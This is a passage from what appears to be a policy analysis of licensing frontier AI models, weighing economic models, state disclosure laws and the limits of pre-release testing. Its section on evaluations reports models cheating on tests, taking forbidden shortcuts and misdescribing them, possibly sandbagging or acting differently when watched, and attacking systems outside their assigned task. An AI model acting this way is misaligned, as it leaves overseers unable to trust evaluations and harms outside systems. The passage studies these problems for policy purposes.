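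The best policy sets three cut-offs for officials' confidence that a product is good. With invented numbers, they might want a company to abandon Heron if confidence falls below 30%, release it once confidence reaches 90%, and withdraw it if confidence later drops to 50%. An unregulated firm earns the same whether the product is good or bad, so it would release immediately and never withdraw. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to change this: charging the firm for harm, ordering withdrawals, and requiring approval before release while keeping the power to withdraw.

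They prove that the best mix depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, regulators should set the approval and withdrawal standards at their ideal levels and use liability to stop firms from pursuing too many doubtful products. If the benefit is large, firms may give up on promising products too soon, so regulators should drop liability and make both standards more lenient than the ideal.

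AI companies could cite this as an argument for a gentle licence, since a good frontier model plausibly benefits many people who never pay for it. The argument works for some harms. In the theoretical model, a bad product does damage only while it is on the market. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice fits that description fairly well, but Heron doesn't, because one successful misuse could do most of the damage in a day. Products in the theoretical model also stay good or bad for ever, whereas a real AI model can become dangerous when a customer connects it to new tools.

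Withdrawal may be expensive even when it works. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only once they are under way, and work out when a regulator should promise not to review them again. Their example is a company merger, but a model that thousands of other businesses have built into their products would raise the same problem.

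In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that might prove disastrous. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur. If it does, it damages every sector that uses the new technology, in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

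A sector should adopt when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster soon, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the value of everything it would then lose. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that adoption should therefore be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. In their numerical example, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one will ever come would have fallen to about 8%.

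Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology's capability, and a short delay gives up little compared with the wealth that faster growth would bring. This holds when the potential damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth should lead to more adoption.

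The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The example discounts the future at 4% a year. Permanent damage that grows at 2.6% a year then has a present value of 71 times its first year's amount, but at 3.8% the multiple rises to 500 because the growth rate is so close to the discount rate. If growth exceeded the discount rate, the sums would be infinite, so the model can't be used for the explosive growth that some forecasters expect from AI.

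Acemoglu and Lensman's model also supports restricting the use of a technology by sector, which is different from licensing Heron itself. They show that firms adopt too fast when they ignore part of the damage, and that taxes set sector by sector would correct this. Where such taxes are impractical, a government can do some good by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Sector restrictions would not cover a novice with a pathogen, who is not part of any sector.

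The models differ most on whether people learn about a technology while its release is delayed. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, for simplicity, that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology, so they keep learning during a delay. Ottaviani and Wickelgren assume that new information comes only from use, so a delay produces none. AI is probably somewhere in between. Researchers learn a lot about an AI model in the laboratory, but users discovered step-by-step prompting, and researchers might not have found it during a longer wait before release.

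### Whether society would respond anyway

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argues directly for a high *c*. Barnett thinks events in 2023 had already refuted the assumption, found in many stories of AI catastrophe, that governments and the public will hardly react until it is too late, which Barnett calls the assumption of an inattentive humanity. The evidence Barnett gives is an American executive order, a British summit and wide press coverage, all at a time when Barnett considers AI to have been still fairly harmless.

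Barnett expected capabilities to grow continuously and noticeably over years, giving people time to see individual models fail and to study the failures. He also argued that people plan ahead, often listen to experts, and care about not being killed. For these reasons, he expected ever stricter rules by default. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models.

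Barnett worried more about hasty regulation. In 1998 Congress passed a copyright law that banned getting round digital locks, even where the copying was legal, and some argue that it has discouraged cryptography research ever since. By April 2024, Barnett's *Quick takes* described views that made him less likely to support heavy AI regulation.

Events since then support much of this. Three states have passed frontier AI laws, and the White House changed its policy within two months of Mythos. The worry about haste also looks justified after the government's handling of Fable 5. Congress has not yet acted, but the period Barnett's forecast covers won't end for years.

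However, the argument depends on having years between the first warnings and the worst dangers. An equally attentive public would do worse if it had only months. The argument also doesn't count against licensing itself, because a licensing law is one way society might respond. It mainly supports waiting to see what goes wrong before choosing the rules, which is good advice for dangers that are preceded by warnings.

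### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes a more fundamental objection to licensing. It classes licences to build or distribute powerful AI as nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits who can obtain a capability. It favours resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks wherever they come from.

They argue that risks are hard to identify before deployment, that malicious developers can ignore a licensing requirement, and that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. A society that relies on keeping models out of the wrong hands is badly exposed when weights leak or training becomes cheap. Defences against later steps in an attack, such as controls on dangerous biological materials, don't have this weakness because they work whether a terrorist used Heron or a textbook.

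They also object to calculations like those in the table. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair objection to treating 12.6% as a finding. It is a weaker objection to the formula, which shows what someone must believe to support or oppose a licence. A legislature that rejects a licence is also relying on a judgement about the odds.

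Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an intervention is harder to justify when it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The June directive against Anthropic arguably did all three. The MONITOR Act would do only the first two, since Congress would have debated and passed it.

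They argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can gain a few months at most. The seven months between Mythos and GLM 5.3 support this. A licence that kept Mythos off the market would have delayed the danger without removing it.

But a delay of a few months can help a lot. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that evaluation before deployment, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They point out that computer security survived internet worms and automated tools that found flaws far faster than people could, because defenders used the same tools and improved their software. They also admit that attackers had the upper hand for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today. A seven-month delay averts a good deal of harm if hospitals use it to fix their systems, but only postpones the attacks if they do nothing.

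Resilience and licensing are therefore partly substitutes and partly complements. Resilience raises *c* in the formula, and under fast continuous gains, a rise from 30% to 45% would be enough to make the licence no longer worthwhile. But resilience takes time to build, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at the slow, cooperative work it needs. They think the government should get better at that work, which seems right over ten years but much less convincing over two.

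### Early rules and the capacity to act later

Even if licensing isn't worthwhile while gains are gradual, it might prepare the licensing authority for faster progress. An authority that had examined models for several years before progress sped up would already have secure computers, trained testers and practice at making decisions.

In a rough check using the invented numbers, the licence costs 1% of the harm under gradual gains and saves 0.65%, a net loss of 0.35%. Suppose experience with the licence raised the regulator's chance of acting in time from 50% to 80% once gains became fast. The licence would then avert 20% of the harm instead of 12.6%, which is worth another 0.76% at a 10% chance of danger. On these figures, and with one model in each period, the early licence is worthwhile if the chance of a later fast period is above about 47%. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes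 that officials learn the right things from quiet years and that no cheaper law would teach them as much.

Three states already have frontier AI laws that are less burdensome than licensing. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use the same core template. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

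The template relies on disclosure. A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, prescribed no particular standards, and gave developers 15 days to report an incident. New York allows 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

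Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit every year. According to CSIS, earlier versions of the California and New York bills required outside evaluation or audit, but legislators removed the requirement from both. The Illinois law also requires a developer's published framework to address risks from internal use, which the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not cover. Illinois's penalties are mild, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), whereas the Senate's 2025 bill would have charged at least $1 million a day. The Illinois bill also gives private citizens no right to sue under it (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*), so it does little to provide the liability half of Shavell's combination.

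Heron would go on sale under all three laws, as it would under a registration scheme, because its maker can't disclose a problem it hasn't found. If the company did less testing than it had promised, officials might not find out. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

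Supporters of SB 53 can reasonably answer that the law is meant as a first step. In its findings (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025), the legislature describes incident reporting as a way for the government to respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, and anticipates that further laws may be necessary for smaller developers. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the underlying difficulty an evidence dilemma, in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work and those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence about risks and building the government's ability to check what companies tell it.

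Under gradual gains, disclosure is probably a better trade-off than a licence. It raises *c* by helping outsiders notice problems sooner, and it builds some of the same capacity without delaying harmless models. It does less for harms that arrive all at once, since a report 15 days after a pandemic starts is of little use. It also gives officials no practice at refusing a model and defending that refusal in court.

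The other limitation is that the Illinois audits don't begin until January 2028, about 14 months after Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

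## Whether tests before release can detect a capability jump

With the invented figures, a licence did best when a jump was visible in a finished but unreleased model. That result assumed that tests would reveal 60% of dangers. Testers are fairly good at finding an ability in a finished model if they know what to look for. They are much worse at predicting the ability before training, or predicting what the model will do once users give it new tools or more computing time.

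### Predicting a jump before training

A language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly during training, and larger models reach lower errors in a similarly regular way. Particular abilities can be much less regular. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of "emergent" abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, which smaller models lacked and larger ones had. Extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted these abilities. If dangerous abilities arrive like this, a regulator can't learn much about the next model from the last one.

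Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring, because many of the tests gave no credit for an answer that was nearly right. With measures that gave partial credit, performance often improved steadily instead of jumping.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance of finishing the task is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

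| Success at each step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the whole task | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and a model must get all of them right to finish it. A tester who counts only finished tasks will see little change as the model's success rate on each step rises from 50% to 70%. The share of tasks finished then jumps from 11% to 60% as the success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%. A tester who scores each step will see the improvement throughout.

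Regulators should score the steps as well as the outcome. But a jump can still be dangerous even if the scoring explains it. Someone who gets only nine of the ten steps in making a pathogen right has not made one, so the danger rises with the figures in the bottom row of the table. The calculation may also understate the danger, because a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes will finish more often than the table suggests.

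Scoring steps also leaves some measurement problems unsolved. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an online essay, points out that no AI score has equal units, as a thermometer does. A small rise in a score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

More recent work suggests that some abilities really do appear abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on a finding that models of the same size often either solve a task reliably or fail it completely, depending on the random numbers used to start their training, though larger models are more likely to succeed. Its experiments used small models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights), and ten random starts for each size. An ability appeared suddenly when a model learned which earlier words to use for that task. Scoring alone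 can't easily explain why one model learns a task and another, identical except for its random start, doesn't. If this also happens in frontier models, which are vastly larger, officials who approve a training plan can know only how likely the resulting model is to have a given ability.

The order in which models learn skills may give early warning of a jump. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned skills in much the same order, even across different families and training data. A developer could use that order to check whether a model in training is learning skills earlier than expected. But even if one skill reliably comes before a dangerous one, the gap between them may be short.

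Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, obtained more exact forecasts for one simple skill, induction, which means noticing that a pattern from earlier in a text is repeating and continuing it. Howe studied 30 small models with identical settings and tried to predict when each would learn this skill. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous piece of text. The time this component formed predicted the order in which the models learned induction almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977, 95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995), with a typical warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the model's falling error ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

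Howe then tried to break the method with an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful on its own. In ten runs where the models could not learn induction, the component formed anyway, causing a false alarm each time. A stricter rule, which required more of the mechanism to be present, produced no false alarms. Forecasts like these require knowing how an ability works inside the model, and nobody knows this about the ability to help a novice with a pathogen. They also arrive during training, too late for a regulator deciding whether the run should begin.

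Forecasters of frontier AI capabilities mostly extend past trends, and a recent forecast was badly wrong. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* examines how long a task, measured by the time a human needs for it, a model can complete with 50% success without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters made a median prediction that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then tested GPT-6 Astra and estimated its time horizon at around 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because few of the test tasks were too hard for the model.

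### Finding it in the finished model

A test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. Breaking into a test network shows that a model has that ability, but failing to do so may reflect poor elicitation or too little computing time rather than a lack of ability.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The hardest test the model completed was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person about 20 hours to carry out. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and performance was still improving at that limit,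 so an attacker using more tokens could probably have done better on the same network. A well-defended company would be harder to attack, though, because AISI's network had no active defenders and AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

By December AISI had a much harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

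Tests of single skills made the same change look much smaller. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges. Astra scored 100% against Sol's 94% in simulated network attacks, and 100% against 85% in finding and exploiting software flaws. They were nearly level on evading detection, at 52% and 51%. An official who saw only these scores might have called Astra a modest upgrade, but Irregular found a sharp increase overall, and AISI's test went from no successes to success on every attempt. The ten-step calculation predicts this pattern. A licence test should therefore include complete attacks as well as single skills, even though complete attacks take much longer to build and run.

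Tests can also fail when officials need them most. In June, before the public launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task it could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

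METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded, based on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That was a reasonable inference about GPT-5.6, but a regulator that relied on the trend whenever its tests failed would approve models that had jumped above the trend, which are the models a licence is supposed to catch.

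Companies also assess new models partly by comparing them with earlier ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones. It based this partly on the finding that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model out of the higher category. Comparing a model with its predecessor saves work when the two are similar, and the tests behind this comparison could at least have revealed a large difference. The comparison helps much less when the new model no longer has the old weaknesses, because evaluators must then work out what it can do almost from scratch.

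Test suites also run out of hard tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimated an early version of Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take people 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people that long. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A suite without enough hard tasks can still reveal a jump. If a model suddenly completes every task, officials know that its abilities exceed what the suite can measure, even if they can't tell by how much.

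Smaller jumps are easier to miss. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, to be on trend, with an estimated time horizon of 162 minutes. The estimate's range was 75 to 350 minutes, so twice that time horizon would still have fallen within it.

A surprisingly high score also needs checking before anyone treats it as a capability jump. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, 475 times each, and all five took forbidden shortcuts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the rates ran from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models called them wrong less than half the time. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did rather than simply ask it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes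 a pass weaker evidence of safety in ordinary use.

### Access and time

Evaluators work with whatever access a company offers. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025. For Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, it had API access over 10 business days and used five tasks in an evaluation it called preliminary (METR, 2026). METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

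Anthropic's system card said that the company's measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI, and that outside testing was consistent with this. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but it attributed only part of the acceleration to AI, so the two findings are compatible. However, METR's conclusion required internal data that ten days of API access would not have provided. Even that data left a lot of doubt, since METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

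The companies also had some control over what METR could publish. Anthropic could review and edit the summary on Opus 5.5, although METR signed off on the final text. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public still shouldn't treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

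Government testers have similar problems. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they worked. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) describes reports that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access altogether, but because companies cooperate voluntarily, it has no remedy if one stops.

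In the United States, CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, when it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) notes that every major American frontier company was then taking part. CAISI's findings on Fable 5 are still secret, but it did publish an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, which it put about eight months behind the frontier. That assessment helps with judging how fast abilities spread, but outsiders can't tell from it whether CAISI would recognise a capability jump.

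Better access would not remove every obstacle, because realistic tests can be dangerous. In one hacking test, AISI gave AI agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took action against real people and systems outside the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk tests after reporting the incident in August, and was able to resume most of its evaluations around the start of October, having added live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits are sensible, but they may make a test less like a real attack and so lower the score.

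Testing in simulation avoids the danger but is less realistic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which other AI models simulated the computer systems, so no action had real effects. GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. This is useful evidence about what the model tends to do, but weaker evidence about whether such attacks would have succeeded against real systems.

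A licensing law could solve several of these problems by requiring companies to give evaluators access to internal data and a version of the model without safeguards for as long as the tests need. It could also let evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's consent. Evaluators would still be unable to test for abilities that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### What changes after the test

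Even a perfect test covers a model only with the tools and computing time that the testers used. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training computation would improve a model as much as each of several techniques added later, such as web browsing or better prompting. On the benchmarks they helped with, most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures are old, and developers now build many of the techniques into their models before release, so the gains that remain for users may be smaller.

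More recent gains can still be substantial. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark when it worked alone and 91.9 when it used subagents that each handled part of the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point difference on ARC-AGI-3 also came from the setup around the model. In AISI's April tests, models got further in the network attack as their token budgets grew. A company or a customer could make any of these changes without altering the weights that officials had approved.

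Developers also update the weights. A month after its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. An approval based on the April results would have been out of date by the middle of May.

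Tests before release can also miss rare outputs that appear once many people use a model. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a weapon, a test with 1,000 requests has only about a 0.1% chance of finding any. After a million requests from the public, the chance that the model has produced such instructions at least once is 63%.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict rare failures from a small test. They measure the probability that each request will cause a failure, even when that probability is tiny, rather than recording only whether it does. They then look at how quickly the highest probability rises as they test more requests.

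Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 (10^4) tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10^3). The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the method assumes that it will fall by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in requests. It would then be 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.69 for 100,000, so the most dangerous request would succeed about once in 180 tries and then about once in 49. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten most dangerous requests in the test.

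Researchers tested a new forecasting method on Claude models, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The method used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The typical error, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler statistical method had a typical error of about 250. The simpler method also underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new one. Underestimates are the errors that matter most for safety.

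A forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be good enough for a licensing decision. If the forecast is one success in 100 tries and officials would object to anything above one in a million, they should refuse a license even if the forecast is 50 times too high. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues assumed the public would send the same kinds of requests as the testers, but attackers learn from their failures and change their approach. The method also can't predict what an existing model will do with software that nobody has written yet.

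Officials can allow for some later change by testing with much larger computing budgets than most users have and checking whether scores are still rising when the budget runs out. But no similar test could have revealed Heron's danger if that danger depended on laboratory software that did not yet exist.

### Stating the assumptions behind a test

If tests are this uneven, officials need to know how much weight a particular pass can bear. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers list the assumptions behind their tests and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the answers. (Peter Barnett, of MIRI, is not the Barnett who expects society to adopt stricter rules by default.)

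They identify three main assumptions behind a test of an existing model. The first is that testers have thought of every way the model could do harm. The second is that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the dangerous ones, so that a model that fails the test could not do the dangerous tasks either. The third is that testers have brought out the model's full ability.

Suppose Heron's testers use a written exam on laboratory methods as a stand-in for the ability to help someone make a pathogen, and Heron fails. This is reassuring only if nobody could make a pathogen with help from a model that fails the exam. If Heron is bad at exams but good at spotting what went wrong in a photograph of a failed experiment, the exam has missed the danger. Heron's maker would have had to explain in writing why exam results were good evidence, and a biologist reading this might well have noticed that the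 exam didn't test that skill.

Predicting the next model's abilities requires more assumptions. Developers usually watch for a precursor, a milder ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one. They have to assume that the dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor, and that the gap between the two, in time and training computation, will be large enough for someone to notice. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify either assumption rigorously, and they quote Sam Altman's description of predicting an untrained model's abilities as a "fun guessing game". The newer experiments with small models suggest that skills arrive in a fairly stable order, which supports the first assumption a little but doesn't settle the second.

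Barnett and Thiergart are more optimistic about testing for misuse than about testing AI systems that act on their own. For misuse, testers can compare themselves with the criminals they are worried about. If experts can't get dangerous help from a model without safeguards, a novice using a monitored version probably can't either. But an autonomous system might find a way to cause harm that no human would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test, and Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently rule out either possibility.

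They want development to stop if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if a developer's justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability. Since they believe many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, applying this rule to frontier models today would probably halt most of the work. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature that wants a halt should vote for one openly rather than pass a licensing law that no applicant can satisfy.

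*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a more flexible version, called a Validity Case. A developer would have to support each claim with evidence, nobody could rely on the claim beyond what that evidence supports, and others would have an effective way to challenge and correct it. The evidence required would depend on how severe an error would be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives were. Under this rule, a company might release a model through an API after tests too weak to justify publishing its weights. This seems a better basis for a licence, although it gives officials more discretion, which makes their decisions harder to predict.

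### Refusing a model without proof of danger

A licence test is most likely to catch a jump in an ability that officials already worry about, such as hacking, and that the finished model has before release. Even a test that is too easy would show that something had changed. A licence test would probably miss an ability nobody had thought to check, and would miss one that depends on tools invented later. A jump could also happen while a company is using the model internally, before any official has seen it.

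Officials will often have to decide without a clear result. How much a pass should reassure them depends on how reliably the tests catch dangerous models. Suppose Heron has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the tests never flag a harmless model by mistake. If the tests catch 60% of dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance to about 4% (0.04 divided by 0.94). If they catch 90%, a pass reduces it to about 1%. If cheating or an exhausted test suite has made the result meaningless, the chance stays at 10%.

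Now suppose that delaying Heron's release for more tests would do 1% as much harm as a dangerous model would, and that the extra tests would find half of the remaining dangers in time to prevent them. After the weaker test, the delay would avert about 2% of the dangerous model's harm, so it would be worthwhile. After the stronger test, it would avert only about 0.5%, so officials should allow the release. The best practical argument for making developers state their assumptions is that the company could report the same pass in both cases, and officials could tell them apart only if they knew how good the test was.

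OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its own model when, while still assessing Astra before release, it said that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the most serious category in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI had placed its earlier models one category lower. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which might suggest that OpenAI was too cautious but doesn't prove it, because this result is also a lower bound.

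No developer can rule out everything, so an official who disliked a company could refuse any model it made. A law could reduce this risk by requiring officials who refuse a model to name the assumption that failed and the evidence that would settle the matter. They might write, for example, that Heron's score was still rising when its computing budget ran out, and that they would decide again after a test with ten times the budget. The company would then know what to do next, and a judge could check whether the reason was genuine. Anthropic had neither advantage in June, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in a letter that gave no specifics.

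## Licensing release, internal use or training

The MONITOR Act would license only release. Even good tests before a March release would come too late if thieves copied Heron's weights in February, or if Heron caused damage while its developer was using it internally. Whether licensing only release is enough depends on how much a frontier model can do before outsiders may use it, and in 2026 frontier models could do a great deal at that stage.

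### The argument for an earlier licence

Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a deployment licence, which a developer needs before making a model widely available, from a development licence, which it needs before building the model. The deployment licence is the more familiar kind. As with medicines, the developer shows that it has met a set of safety standards, and it keeps the licence only as long as it meets them.

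They give several reasons why this may be inadequate for models that could cause large-scale harm. Somebody can steal or leak the weights before release, and well-resourced thieves will try harder as models become more valuable. Development and deployment also overlap, because staff and paid testers use a model on a smaller scale before the public does. A company may never sell access to some models if it prefers to sell the models' inventions. An authority that oversaw development would also anticipate changes sooner and could update its rules faster.

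In 2023 they thought licensing the AI systems of that time could be too burdensome. They would require licences only for activities where the evidence points to large-scale harm and other rules look too weak.

The point about theft is sound, but it supports compulsory security more than licensing, since a law could simply require good security and fine companies that lack it. Ord (2025) adds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights are worth less if a model needs a lot of computing power for each answer. The thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay to run the model.

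The point about internal use is harder to address with other rules, and companies can keep a model private for a long time. DeepMind announced its language model Gopher in December 2021, but Anderljung and colleagues infer from its documentation that it was already a year old.

### Unreleased models in the autumn of 2026

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Later that month Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives a faster method for a logic problem that many theorists had believed to need exponential time. An internal Claude model had found the core of the method with no human input. A release licence would not have applied in either case, because the companies used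 the models internally and published only the results.

New mathematics is mostly welcome, but discoveries about encryption can be dangerous. On 2 December, three US agencies, including the NSA, said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. But the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Upgrading encryption later would not protect data they had already copied.

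Some coverage overstated the news. Tangermann (2026) acknowledges below the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no AI company has publicly announced a way to break commonly used public-key encryption. A few days before the NSA's call, Anthropic had announced possible weaknesses in the planned defences against quantum computers, a less urgent problem.

It isn't clear from the public accounts which models made the discoveries that the companies disclosed, or whether those models were already public. This makes little difference for a release licence, because the danger lies in the method for attacking a cipher, and anyone who has the method no longer needs the model that found it. A company could find such a method with an unreleased model and have the method stolen by a spy without ever needing a licence. In this case the companies told the government, but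 a release licence would not have required them to.

### Use inside the company

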